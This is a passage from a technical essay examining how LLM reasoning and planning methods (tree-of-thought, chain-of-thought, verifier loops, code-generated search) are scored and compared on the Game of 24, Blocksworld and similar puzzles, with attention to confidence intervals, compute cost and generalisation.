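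If the 74% for tree-of-thought search counts a puzzle as solved when any of five answers is correct, it is a best-of-5 accuracy, and comparing it with the 4% mean accuracy of chain-of-thought prompting is unfair to chain-of-thought. With a mean accuracy of 4%, chain-of-thought prompting would have an expected best-of-5 accuracy of at most 18.5%, which it would reach if every puzzle were equally hard for it. The limit for input-output prompting is 31.5%. Tree-of-thought search would still be far ahead, but its lead over chain-of-thought would shrink from 70 points to somewhere above 55.

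Yao later repeated the search with the released program and published the log. It records whether each returned answer was correct, so anyone can check how that run was scored. Yao reports a score of 69% and attributes the difference from the earlier 74% to randomness in GPT-4's output.

### How much a score could change by chance

Two runs of the same search differed by five points, so a small gap between methods may be due to chance. Fricke and colleagues' automatic tuning gained three points on the same 100 puzzles, but a rerun without any tuning might have changed the score as much.

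Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range built so that it contains the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments. For a share p̂ of n puzzles, the Wilson interval works well even when n is small:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Result | Puzzles solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, tree-of-thought, b = 5 | 74 of 100 | 65–82% |
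| Game of 24, tree-of-thought, b = 1 | 45 of 100 | 36–55% |
| Game of 24, best of 100 chains | 49 of 100 | 39–59% |
| Game of 24, best of 100 direct answers | 33 of 100 | 25–43% |
| Crosswords, tree-of-thought | 4 of 20 | 8–42% |
| Crosswords, tree-of-thought without pruning | 1 of 20 | 1–24% |

The advantage of b = 5 over both b = 1 and single answers is very unlikely to be due to chance. The rerun's 69% is well inside the confidence interval for the original 74%. Chain-of-thought prompting's best-of-100 lead over input-output prompting is probably real, since a 16-point gap would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the two prompts were equally good. With only 20 crossword puzzles, the intervals are too wide to show whether pruning helps to finish a grid.

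Both methods worked on the same puzzles, so a paired comparison would be more sensitive. It counts the puzzles that only one of the methods solved and ignores those that both solved or both missed. It requires each puzzle's result, which the published logs contain but most papers leave out.

Narrowing the interval takes more puzzles. Measuring a score near 70% to within three points either way takes about 900. More answers per puzzle help less than one would expect, because answers to the same puzzle resemble each other. Bay and Yearick compare this to a survey that questions every member of a household, since ten people from one household give the pollster less information than ten strangers would.

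The same correction that survey researchers use applies here. Let ρ be the correlation between the correctness of two answers to the same problem. Then n answers per problem are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, and however large n becomes, the value never exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand answers are worth about ten.

The two published scores for GPT-4's direct answers on the Game of 24 give a lower limit for ρ. Even if the 33 solved puzzles had all been equally easy, ρ would be about 0.16, and the 10,000 answers would carry at most as much information as about 600 independent ones. The interval around 7.3% would then run from about 5% to 9%. The same calculation for chain-of-thought answers gives 3% to 5%. The real intervals are wider, because the solved puzzles surely weren't equally easy. Direct answers clearly had the higher mean accuracy on these 100 puzzles, but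 the order could change on another 100 of similar difficulty.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* handles this by resampling whole tasks, keeping all 20 results for each. For GPT-5.2, it reports a mean accuracy of 46.28%, with an interval of 43.12–49.44%. Treating the 10,140 runs as independent would have made the interval about a third as wide.

Repeating the whole test shows how much the score varies by chance. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, three passes of the same agent with the Luna model scored 62%, 69% and 76%. A second agent scored between 66% and 71%, so either could have scored higher in a single pass.

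### Averages over settings, models and tasks

Some mean accuracies are averages over different versions of a method instead of over repeated answers. For example, a tree search has a width, a depth and a limit on the number of trials, and each combination of these settings has its own score.

Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, trained Llama 2 7B on worked solutions and another network to estimate how likely a partial solution was to succeed. They compared two tree searches that use both models. The baseline follows AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and Go, and at each step tends to choose the action it has tried most often. Their version, ReSCALE, divides its trials into rounds. With eight candidates and 24 trials, it tries each candidate once, drops the worse four, tries the others twice each, drops two more, and gives the last two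 four trials each.

The table shows Game of 24 results, in percent, from many settings run at three levels of cost. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across settings.

| Tokens per puzzle | Baseline, average | Baseline, best setting | ReSCALE, average | ReSCALE, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200–2,000 | 74.4 ± 12.0 | 86.7 | 71.6 ± 10.5 | 81.2 |
| 2,000–4,000 | 84.3 ± 1.0 | 86.2 | 83.4 ± 1.4 | 85.9 |
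| 4,000–6,000 | 82.9 ± 1.1 | 84.8 | 85.3 ± 0.6 | 85.9 |

At the lowest cost, the baseline scores 74.4% averaged over settings and 86.7% with the best setting. The large spread shows that the choice of settings matters a great deal there, and doesn't measure the luck of a single run. The same paper reports 54.1 ± 1.0 for drawing 32 answers and returning the one that the trained network scores highest, but that ± is the spread over three random seeds. Treating the two spreads as the same kind of uncertainty would make the search look 12 times less stable.

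The best setting's score is also biased upward if the experimenter uses the test puzzles to pick that setting. Suppose ten settings all have a true success rate of 74%. On 100 puzzles, the highest of their scores would average about 81%. A fair procedure uses other puzzles to pick the setting, as Fricke and colleagues did, and then reports its score on the test set.

The baseline is more accurate than ReSCALE at low and medium search budgets, and ReSCALE is more accurate at high ones. The paper's claim is about this reversal, in which the baseline gets worse when it can search more and ReSCALE doesn't. The reversal doesn't show in the mean accuracy over the three rows, which is 80.5% for the baseline and 80.1% for ReSCALE and makes the two searches look equivalent.

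Averages over models can mislead in the same way. On the Game of 24, writing chains instead of direct answers lowered GPT-4's mean accuracy from 7.3% to 4.0% and raised Llama 3 70B's from 3.5% to 10.4%. Averaged over the two models, direct answers score 5.4% and chains 7.2%, so chains appear to help a little. An average over tasks would also hide that writing out steps added 35 points on school maths and nothing on this puzzle. Anyone choosing a prompt needs the result for their own model and kind of problem.

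### What to report with a score

*SWE Atlas* (2026), a test for coding agents, reports best-of-3, mean and all-3 accuracy side by side for each model. All-3 scores are often only a third to a half of the best-of-3 scores. A reader of a planning experiment needs those figures and a few other facts:

- how many problems there were, and how the experimenter selected them
- how many answers or complete searches the method produced for each problem, and whether the score takes the first, the average, the vote or any correct one
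- what checked the answers, and whether the method could use that check before it gave its final answer
- the model version, the temperature and the prompts
- a confidence interval that treats problems, not answers, as the units, and a note on what any ± refers to
- whether the experimenter chose the settings on the test problems
- the result for each problem and each model, at least in a file, so that others can calculate the measures the paper leaves out

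The well-known Game of 24 comparison, "4% against 74%", needs more detail to be understood. GPT-4 was tested at a temperature of 0.7 on 100 puzzles of medium to high difficulty for humans. A single chain of thought was correct 4.0% of the time, and at least one of 100 chains was correct on 49 puzzles. A single tree search per puzzle, with b = 5, solved 74 puzzles in the first run and 69 in a second. Each search could give up to five answers, and there is no published statement of how the score combined them.

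## Is the comparison fair when the methods use different amounts of computation?

In May 2023, a single chain of thought on the Game of 24 cost about half a cent and a single tree search cost 74 cents, about 157 times as much. More computation usually produces more correct answers whatever the method, so some of the gap between their success rates of 4% and 74% may come from the extra computation rather than the search.

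### What each puzzle cost

Yao and colleagues reported the cost of each method next to its score. In this comparison, they counted a puzzle as solved by input-output or chain-of-thought prompting if at least one of 100 attempts was correct.

| Method | Tokens written per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | Puzzles solved (of 100) | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 direct answers | 1,800 | $0.13 | 33 | $0.39 |
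| 100 chains | 6,700 | $0.47 | 49 | $0.96 |
| One tree search, b = 5 | 5,500 | $0.74 | 74 | $1.00 |

The tree search generated fewer tokens than the 100 chains but cost more, because OpenAI charged for the tokens GPT-4 read as well as those it wrote. At $0.06 per 1,000 tokens written, the search's output accounts for about $0.33 of its $0.74 cost. Most of the rest must have been for prompts. GPT-4 rereads eight worked examples every time it labels a state, whereas the program can draw many chains after GPT-4 reads one prompt once.

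Each solved puzzle cost about the same with chains as with the tree search, and less than half as much with direct answers. But the puzzles that direct answers solved were probably the easiest for GPT-4, and each further answer is less likely to solve a new one. The tree search cost 74 cents per puzzle, which would buy about 157 chains or 570 direct answers. If difficulty varies smoothly from puzzle to puzzle, in a way that fits the published scores, the chains would solve a little over half of the puzzles and the direct answers a little over 40%. On that estimate, the tree search leads the chains by about 20 points at equal cost.

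### Counting calls to the model

Prices change, so Katz and colleagues compare methods by the number of calls to the model. Input-output and chain-of-thought prompting take one call each. Tree-of-thought prompting takes more calls as the search generates more states. The maximum number of states is the number of candidates per state times the number of states kept per level times the depth.

Katz and colleagues cite a figure from Yao and colleagues of about 100 calls for one Game of 24 puzzle. The search settings give nearly the same number. With eight proposals per state and b = 5, the program makes 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 calls for proposals and 8 + 40 + 40 = 88 for evaluations, or 99 in all. This counts the three labels for a state as one call, because the released code requests them together. Counting each label separately would give 275 calls.

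At 100 calls per puzzle, a tree search on all 1,362 puzzles in the collection would take about 136,000 calls and cost roughly $1,000.

However, the number of calls is only a rough measure of computation, because one call may produce a label and two trial sums while another produces a long written search. For this reason, Katz and colleagues exclude from their count the prompts of Sel and colleagues, which put worked searches into the chain. Such a prompt needs only one call per problem, but the text can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The count of one call for input-output prompting also doesn't match the experiments of Yao and colleagues, who drew 100 answers to each puzzle.

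### 150 guesses and a checker

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested the effect of the budget directly. They had GPT-4 answer the same 100 puzzles repeatedly with the same prompt until a sound verifier accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

| Direct answers allowed per puzzle | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 15 | 28 |
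| 25 | 42 |
| 150 | 70 |

The comparison used 150 chains of thought because they took about as much computation as one tree search. Their 70% result is indistinguishable from the tree search's 74%, since the 95% interval around 70% runs from 60% to 78%, and a rerun of the tree search scored 69%.

The cost matching favours the tree search, because Stechly and colleagues based it on the price of chain-of-thought answers but sampled direct answers, which cost about a quarter as much. At the prices Yao and colleagues paid, 150 direct answers would cost around 20 cents, and the procedure stops early on every puzzle it solves.

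The 70% is also about twice the success rate that extrapolating from the 2023 figures gives for 150 direct answers (about 35%). GPT-4 solved 33 puzzles within 100 attempts in the original experiment but 42 within 25 attempts here. A single answer was slightly less likely to be right here (5% against 7.3%), but the correct answers were spread over more puzzles. Stechly and colleagues used a short instruction without worked examples, while Yao and colleagues included five examples. The examples may have made GPT-4 return to the same few expressions, but differences in the model version or the sampling settings could also explain the gap. Either way, input-output prompting can be a weak or a strong baseline depending on details that results tables rarely include.

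Stechly and colleagues' procedure also relies on a verifier while it runs, and the tree search doesn't. They solved 6% of puzzles when they drew 15 answers for each and returned the most common one, and 28% when a verifier chose among 15 answers. Their result therefore shows what GPT-4 and a checker can solve together, and is weaker evidence about planning. A program that plays 4, 9, 10 and 13 at random has about a 29% chance of finding a solution within 150 attempts.

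Even a sound verifier may reject a correct answer. In a sample run on the numbers 1, 1, 4 and 6, GPT-4 wrote (6 / (1 / 4)) * 1, which equals 24 and uses each number once. The verifier reported the expression as malformed because GPT-4 had put a sentence of explanation in front of it.

### When GPT-4 checks its own answers

Most people who use a language model have no verifier, so Stechly and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as the verifier. GPT-4 answered a problem, then checked its answer in response to a separate prompt. If it classified the answer as correct, the program stopped and returned it. Otherwise, the program added GPT-4's criticism to a prompt containing all earlier attempts, and GPT-4 generated another answer, for up to 15 rounds.

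They ran this on 100 instances of each of four problems. In graph colouring, the solver colours the points of a network with a limited number of colours so that no two connected points have the same colour. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with its words replaced by unrelated ones, so that "succumb" is an action and "pain" is a condition. The table shows the percentage of instances solved.

| Set-up | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
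|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 checks and criticizes its own answers | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Verifier reports only right or wrong | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Verifier reports the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| 15 fresh answers, verifier picks | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| 25 fresh answers, verifier picks | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

GPT-4 scored lower on three of the four problems when it checked its own work than when it stopped after its first answer. On Blocksworld its score rose, but by less than it did with a verifier.

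Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little and that the gains come from making many guesses and checking them with a sound verifier. Their figures support this for three of the problems. But on Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, well above the 72% from 25 fresh answers. Being told that "this action needs a clear block" probably helps a model more than being told that an arithmetic expression equals 17.

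The scores fell because GPT-4 made mistakes as a judge. Stechly and colleagues had it judge thousands of proposed solutions, some correct and others wrong in known ways. They then repeated the test with a prompt that had GPT-4 reason step by step before giving its verdict.

| Problem | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) | Wrong accepted, with reasoning first (%) | Correct rejected, with reasoning first (%) |
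|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4 | 20.7 | 0.2 | 4.3 |
| Graph colouring | 6.5 | 95.8 | 10.7 | 60.2 |
| Blocksworld | 18.6 | 15.5 | 7.6 | 23.9 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5 | 97.1 | 3.2 | 72.8 |

Accepting 10.4% of wrong answers matters in the Game of 24 because nearly all of GPT-4's answers are wrong. Of 100 answers, about five are right, and a judge with these error rates accepts four of the right ones and ten of the wrong ones, so the program returns a wrong answer more than twice as often as a right one. GPT-4 was even less accurate when judging its own answers. It judged 95.5% of random expressions correctly, but only 71% of the expressions it had written.

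When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, it made almost none of these errors in the Game of 24. The whole procedure then solved 32% of puzzles instead of 3%, within six percentage points of the version whose verifier reports the first error. The judge wrote 17 times as many tokens, which more than doubled the cost of checking. On the other three problems, the reasoning made little difference to the final score (0% for graph colouring, 53% for Blocksworld and 5% for Mystery Blocksworld).

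### What this means for the state evaluator

Tree-of-thought prompting depends on the same kind of judgement, since GPT-4 labels every state in the tree. These labels probably contain errors of the sort Stechly and colleagues measured, but their results don't refute the method, because it uses the judgements differently.

In the self-checking procedure, one wrong acceptance ends the attempt, and one wrong rejection discards a correct solution. In a tree search with b = 5, either mistake usually affects only one branch, and the program adds up three labels before it drops a state. If GPT-4 wrongly rejected a state 20% of the time and the labels were independent, all three would be wrong less than 1% of the time. The labels usually agree, so the true rate is higher.

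The judgements also differ. The evaluation prompt for the Game of 24 has GPT-4 try a few sums before it gives a label, which is closer to the version with reasoning than to the one that allowed only a number and a verdict. GPT-4 has to judge three numbers at the first level and two at the last level before the answer. Deciding whether 4, 13 and 19 can make 24 requires a small search, unlike checking a finished expression. Stechly and colleagues did not test judgements of this kind.

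Their finding applies most directly to the end of the search, where GPT-4 judges whole expressions and a user without a verifier gets the one it rates highest.

Stechly and colleagues credit much of the tree search's success to its classical algorithm. They also expect that the search will not scale beyond small puzzles, but they did not test this on larger ones.

### Writing the search once

If a puzzle's rules are simple enough for a program to check an answer, they may also be simple enough for a program to generate the moves. Katz and colleagues use this idea in their method, Thought of Search. GPT-4 writes the successor function and the goal test in Python, and a person reads the code and reports any mistakes. An ordinary breadth-first search then uses this code on every puzzle without further calls to the model.

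They repeated the procedure five times. On average, GPT-4 needed 1.2 attempts to write a successor function that the person accepted, and one attempt for the goal test. With each of the five resulting programs, breadth-first search solved 1,361 of the 1,362 puzzles and reported that the other had no solution. Running all the puzzles took between 1.92 and 6.83 seconds on a laptop-class processor, which is at most as long as a single call to GPT-4 took at the time.

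Katz and colleagues count this as a 100% success rate, but the one puzzle left without a solution probably has one. Exactly 1,362 sets of four numbers from 1 to 13 can make 24, and the collection has exactly 1,362 puzzles. Their published goal test accepts a state only if its last number equals 24 exactly. Python rounds 8 ÷ 3, so for 3, 3, 8 and 8 it computes 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) as 23.99999999999999, and the test rejects the only solution. That puzzle is probably the missing one. Using exact fractions would fix the problem.

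The printed successor function also omits negative differences, because it always subtracts the smaller number from the larger. From 6 and 4, for example, it produces 2 but not −2. It therefore doesn't meet the definition of completeness, but the search still finds a solution. Any solution that passes through −2 can be rewritten to pass through 2 by changing an addition to a subtraction or the reverse.

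Both gaps show that the guarantees of a classical search hold only if the code is right, and a person reading the code can miss an error. Even so, solving 1,361 puzzles with two or three calls to GPT-4 is far better than solving 74 out of 100 with about 10,000 calls.

Cao and colleagues replaced the person's feedback with tests that run automatically, in a system called AutoToS. It works in four steps:

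1. The model writes both functions.
2. The program runs the goal test on known examples. If the test gives a wrong result, the program reports the mistake and has the model explain and fix it.
3. The program runs a search on a few problems and checks every move for obvious faults. In the Game of 24, each move must leave exactly one fewer number. It also checks that the code finishes within a second and doesn't alter the state it received.
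4. The program checks whether the successor function produces a list of known successors, and reports any that are missing.

A person still has to supply the examples, but doesn't have to read code. The list for 1, 1, 4 and 6 includes states with −3 and −5, so step 4 would have caught the missing negative numbers. The tests would catch a rounding error only if the examples include a puzzle such as 3, 3, 8 and 8.

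Cao and colleagues tested five models on the Game of 24, small crosswords, Blocksworld, a set of logic questions and Sokoban, in which a worker pushes boxes to marked positions in a warehouse. They allowed at most ten calls per function and repeated each experiment five times. On every problem, most models produced code that solved all the test instances in at least one of the five trials. This is a best-of-five result, so someone who ran the procedure once could get worse code. The program validates every solution, so a user would at least notice the failures. Cao and colleagues left out three other models, including Llama 3 70B, because their code performed poorly.

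Thought of Search measures the performance of the whole system rather than the model's planning, because GPT-4 correctly describes the rules and the search does all the planning. The Game of 24 is also a common programming exercise, so GPT-4's training data probably included similar code.

### Larger puzzles

Breadth-first search solves the Game of 24 easily because the game's search tree has at most 4,573 states. *LLM-Generated Heuristics for AI Planning* (2025) points out that the Thought of Search experiments all used small, finite problems.

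On their project page, Katz and colleagues show how fast the tree grows when the player gets more numbers. They give "around 27,000 states" for five numbers, but this seems to be a slip, because the first operation has 60 possible results, each with a four-number tree below it, for a total of about 274,000. Six numbers give more than 24 million states, and at about 32 numbers the states outnumber the particles in the known universe.

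The four-number puzzles took between 1.4 and 5 milliseconds each. If the time grows in proportion to the size of the tree, a six-number puzzle would take between 8 and 27 seconds, and a seven-number puzzle between 16 minutes and an hour. Storing a whole level of the tree would also become a problem.

The number of calls in a tree-of-thought search grows much more slowly. With eight proposals per state and b = 5, a six-number puzzle would take about 190 calls, less than twice as many as a four-number one. Because the search discards almost all candidate states, its success rate would depend even more on GPT-4's early labels. A first state with five numbers left is also much harder to judge than one with three.

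Classical planning programs search large trees using a heuristic to choose what to explore first. Katz and colleagues expect language models to write these heuristics as code too, and *LLM-Generated Heuristics for AI Planning* pursues the same idea. Such code can evaluate every state without calling the model again, whereas tree-of-thought prompting calls the model to evaluate each new state.

### A fixed budget of queries

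Another way to compare methods fairly is to give them all the same budget and see which solves the most problems. Pendurkar and Sharon do this in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*. They compare their search, which ranks states by the probabilities the model gave to the thoughts, with depth-first search and beam search, which use a separate evaluation prompt.

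Each thought uses one unit of the search budget, or two if the model also evaluates it. With a budget of 30, depth-first search can generate 15 thoughts because it evaluates each one, while policy-guided search can generate 30 because it doesn't. This assumes that evaluating a thought takes as much computation as writing one. Each search stops at the first finished answer, whether or not it is correct.

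The method guarantees that if a finished answer lies at depth d and the model gives its path a total probability π, the search extends at most d/π states before it reaches a finished answer. For a four-step answer with a probability of 10%, that is 40 states, or 120 thoughts if the program samples three per state. Drawing whole chains independently would take ten attempts on average to produce the same answer, or about 40 thoughts. The guarantee is therefore no better than the average for repeated chains. In practice, a search can need less computation than the guarantee allows because it doesn't write the same first steps repeatedly.

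Pendurkar and Sharon set the budgets large enough for depth-first search to finish an answer to every problem. These are the percentages of problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved. PrOntoQA is a collection of logic questions that require several steps of deduction.

| Problem | Policy-guided search | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 2 actions | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| Blocksworld, 4 actions | 28.6 | 19.0 |
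| Blocksworld, 6 actions | 17.8 | 9.2 |
| Blocksworld, 8 actions | 10.6 | 4.6 |
| Blocksworld, 10 actions | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| Blocksworld, 12 actions | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Sorting five numbers by swaps | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| PrOntoQA | 70.4 | 49.0 |

Policy-guided search did at least as well as depth-first search in all these comparisons, and in the same tests with three other small models. Pendurkar and Sharon give two reasons. Depth-first search uses half its budget on evaluations, and it commits to its first choice. If the model slightly prefers a wrong first step, the search explores everything below it before trying the alternative, and often stops at a wrong answer there. Depth-first search was slightly ahead at one intermediate budget on four-action Blocksworld problems, because it reaches finished answers sooner.

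Beam search with three states per level did well on two-action problems but badly on longer ones, where it used up its computation budget before reaching an answer. The tree search for the Game of 24 is similar, with five states per level. It was tested with a large budget, so we can infer little about how it would do with a small one.

These experiments compare ways of searching a tree. They don't show whether search beats sampling chains of thought, because no method in the comparison uses the same amount of computation to sample chains repeatedly. The absolute scores are also low. Even with search, the 8B model solved only a third of problems that need two actions, such as picking up one block and stacking it on another. In the Game of 24, more than 40% of the steps that a 1B model proposed were invalid, too many for search to make up for, so Pendurkar and Sharon left the game out.

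### Where no program can check the answer

Yao and colleagues wanted to test a general method on problems that defeat ordinary prompts and have answers a program can score. They weren't trying to build a good player of the Game of 24. The objections from Katz and colleagues show that a short program is the right tool for that puzzle, but whether tree-of-thought prompting helps on other tasks depends on how much of a task someone can write down as rules.

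A crossword lies in between. A program can check that two crossing words share a letter, but seeing that "amass" answers "To heap" takes knowledge of English. The model has to supply that knowledge, either during the search or beforehand as a list of candidate words.

Nobody can write a goal test for a coherent passage, so neither a sound verifier nor Thought of Search is available for the writing task. The case for tree-of-thought prompting should therefore be strongest here, but the tree search scored only 0.63 points higher than one chain on a ten-point scale, at about five times the cost. A direct answer that GPT-4 revised up to five times scored slightly higher than the tree search, possibly for a similar cost.

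Without a verifier, the fairest method to compare with tree search in the Game of 24 is voting. Voting over 100 chains solved 9% of the puzzles for 47 cents. The tree search solved 74% for 74 cents, and left the scorer at most five answers to choose from. Budget alone can't explain a gap that large. A stronger competitor would have GPT-4 write many complete answers and check each one by reasoning through it. Stechly and colleagues reached 32% this way in 15 rounds, but they did not try 150. Even if the judge accepted only one wrong answer in 500, a user who drew 150 wrong answers to a puzzle would end up with a false solution about a quarter of the time.

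## Do the gains carry over to formal planning problems?

In the Game of 24, a model that does the arithmetic correctly can hardly break a rule, because the game allows almost any operation on any two numbers. It only has to choose operations that lead to 24. In formal planning problems, the model can also fail by choosing an action that the current state doesn't allow. Blocksworld with five blocks has 50 possible actions (picking up or putting down any of five blocks, and stacking or unstacking any of 20 ordered pairs), but no state allows more than five of them. Searching for the most promising step helps little if the model rarely proposes an allowed one.

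### How a validator checks a plan

A validator is a program that replays a plan. Starting from the initial state, it checks each action's preconditions and then applies the action's effects. If a precondition isn't met, it stops and reports the action. If it reaches the end of the plan, it checks whether the final state meets the goal. VAL, the validator that Valmeekam and colleagues used, reads only PDDL, so another program first translates the model's English sentences using fixed templates. If that program can't extract a plan from an answer, the answer counts as wrong.

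A plan is executable if every action's preconditions hold when the validator reaches that action, and valid if it also ends with the goal met. A shortest, or optimal, plan is a valid plan with the fewest possible actions.

The difference shows up even with three blocks. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Bohnet, Nova and colleagues, 2024), block A starts on B, and C starts on the table. The goal is to put C on B and A on C.

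| Plan | What the validator finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up C, stack C on B | B isn't clear, because A is on it | Not executable |
| Unstack A from B, stack A on C | A is on C, but C isn't on B | Executable, misses the goal |
| Unstack A from B, put down A, pick up C, stack C on B | C is on B, but A is on the table | Executable, misses the goal |
| Pick up C, put down C, then the six actions below | Both conditions hold after eight actions | Valid |
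| Unstack A from B, put down A, pick up C, stack C on B, pick up A, stack A on C | Both conditions hold after six actions | Valid and shortest |

Two of these plans meet half the goal, but the one that puts C on B needs only two more actions, while the one that puts A on C needs six more, as many as from the starting state. This is because A has to come off C again before C can move. Counting the goal conditions that a plan meets can therefore mislead too.

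A score that counts only valid plans doesn't distinguish a plan that breaks a rule immediately from one that stops two actions short of the goal. Bohnet and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 S, a small Google model, on Logistics problems and categorized its failures on test problems with three to five packages.

| Training problems | Valid | Executable, misses the goal | Not executable |
|---|---|---|---|
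| 3–5 packages | 317 of 500 | 125 | 58 |
| 1–2 packages | 54 of 500 | 237 | 209 |

The share of valid plans understates how much skill the model trained on smaller problems kept on larger ones. Only 11% of its plans were valid, compared with 63%, but 58% were still executable, compared with 88%. It mostly knew what trucks and aeroplanes may do, but often failed to deliver every package.

### GPT-4 with direct answers and chains

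The best-known early test of prompting on formal problems found almost no gain from chain-of-thought prompting. Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Their chain-of-thought prompt had one worked example, which gave the current state and the reason the action was allowed before each action, and the resulting state after it. They also tested Mystery Blocksworld, which uses misleading names such as "attack" for "pick up", and a version that uses random letters and digits as names.

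| Problems | Direct answer, no example | Direct answer, one example | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 210 of 600 | 206 | 214 |
| Blocksworld, misleading names | 1 of 600 | 26 | 54 |
| Blocksworld, random names | 0 of 600 | 12 | not tested |
| Logistics | 15 of 200 | 28 | not tested |

On ordinary Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved almost the same number of problems with all three prompts. When the problems used misleading names, chain-of-thought prompting raised the number of valid plans from 26 to 54, though GPT-4 still failed nine problems in ten. Valmeekam and colleagues don't regard the increase as significant, but it is too large to be due to chance.

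For comparison, 50 people each tried one ordinary problem. Thirty-nine found a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible.

A classical planning program treats the renamed problems the same as the originals. The sharp drop in GPT-4's performance therefore suggests that it relied on what it knew about blocks and hands from its training text, and not only on the rules in the prompt. Confusion from misleading words does not seem to be the whole explanation, because meaningless words lowered its performance just as much.

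To find out why plans failed, Valmeekam and colleagues also judged them by looser rules. One version ignored all preconditions, another ignored everything that an action makes false, and the loosest ignored both. Under the loosest rules, a plan meets the goal "A on C" if it stacks A on C at any point, whatever else happens. About 39% of GPT-4's plans still failed, so many plans lacked a move that the goal required. About a quarter contained all the necessary moves but broke the real rules.

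GPT-4's failed Blocksworld plans were still useful as starting points. LPG, a planning program that repairs a faulty plan until it works, needed 8.9 search steps on average when it started from GPT-4's plans, compared with 15.8 from an empty plan and 20.1 from a random plan of the same length. With misleading names, GPT-4's plans were no better a start than an empty one.

The state-tracking chain scored 36% on Blocksworld. Sel, Jia and Jin later got GPT-4 to 84% with examples that combined a written search with restated states. Restating states can't by itself explain the higher score, because their examples also demonstrated a strategy, while the 2023 state-tracking example only justified each action.

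### Do the examples have to resemble the test?

If a strategy in the examples helps, the next question is how far the model can carry it. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness*, wrote chain-of-thought prompts for Blocksworld that range from very general to very specific:

- The most general prompt only adds "let's think step by step".
- The "progression proof" annotates each action with states and reasons, which works for any PDDL problem.
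- The "universal algorithm" takes every stack apart, puts the blocks on the table and builds the required stacks. It solves any Blocksworld problem, in at most twice the shortest number of actions.
- The "stacking prompt" covers only problems in which all blocks start on the table and must form a single stack.

They compared the prompts on 261 problems of this last, easy kind, with goal stacks of 3 to 20 blocks. The model only has to find the bottom block and stack the others in the order the goal lists them. The table gives the percentage of valid plans.

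| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no examples | 4 | 19 | 10 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5 | 21 | 10 |
| Direct answer, examples from all of Blocksworld | 6 | 14 | 16 |
| Progression proof | 7 | 15 | 5 |
| Universal algorithm | 51 | 37 | 37 |
| Direct answer, examples of stacking | 9 | 18 | 16 |
| Stacking prompt | 59 | 41 | 25 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting helps only when the examples closely match the test problems, and that the models match patterns instead of learning a procedure. Their strongest evidence is that accuracy fell sharply as the stacks grew, whatever the prompt. The example stacks had two or three blocks, and the gains lasted for only a few blocks more. A model that had learned to "put the next block on top" should also be able to build a stack of ten.

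The table supports a weaker conclusion. The universal algorithm applies to every Blocksworld problem, yet it gave GPT-4 most of the gain that the stacking prompt did. The eight-point difference between the two prompts, on 261 problems, could be chance. With Claude 3 Opus, the universal algorithm did clearly better than the stacking prompt. The unsuccessful prompts lacked a strategy. The progression proof, for example, explains why actions are allowed but not how to choose them, and it improved results little or not at all for any of the three models.

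The table also separates the effect of written reasoning from that of similar examples. GPT-4 solved 9% of the problems after seeing example stacking problems with only their plans, and 59% when the examples had the reasoning written out. Chain-of-thought prompting beat input-output prompting by 50 points, a larger gain than tree search made over direct answers in most of the puzzle experiments.

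A model's accuracy can fall on longer plans even when it follows the right procedure, so the fall alone doesn't show that it lacks one. Building a 3-block stack takes 4 actions and a 20-block stack takes 38. If such a model gets each action right 97% of the time, it would solve 89% of the 3-block problems and 31% of the 20-block ones.

Stechly and colleagues tried to rule out accumulated errors as the explanation by having GPT-4 Turbo simplify nested arithmetic expressions in which every intermediate result is a single digit from 1 to 9. Only 118 one-step calculations can occur in such expressions, and the model got all of them right. Its chains still failed on long expressions, so Stechly and colleagues argue that accumulated errors aren't the cause. But each step also requires the model to find the innermost bracket and copy the rest of the expression correctly, which the test of 118 calculations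 didn't measure.

Chain-of-thought prompting did generalize to longer problems on one of their tasks, in which the model had to track whether a coin was heads up after a series of people flipped it or left it alone. A prompt from earlier work, which covered at most four flips, kept GPT-4 Turbo above 90% accuracy until the problems reached 31 steps. Stechly and colleagues attribute this to the task needing little reasoning, since the model only has to count.

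On the longer stacks, GPT-4 Turbo's score with the stacking prompt fell from 41% to 25% when the program took a vote among five chains per problem. For most problems, the five chains gave five different plans, so the program chose among them at random. Stechly and colleagues attribute this to the large number of possible plans, but a stacking problem has only one shortest plan, because the blocks must be stacked from the bottom up. When all five plans differ, at most one of them can be the shortest.

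Bohnet and colleagues also found that, in one case, examples less similar to the test problems worked better. They put 70 solved Blocksworld problems in the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro and tested it on problems with eight or nine blocks. The model's plans were valid 36% of the time when the examples had three to seven blocks, but only 18% of the time when they had eight or nine. Shorter examples may be easier to learn from.

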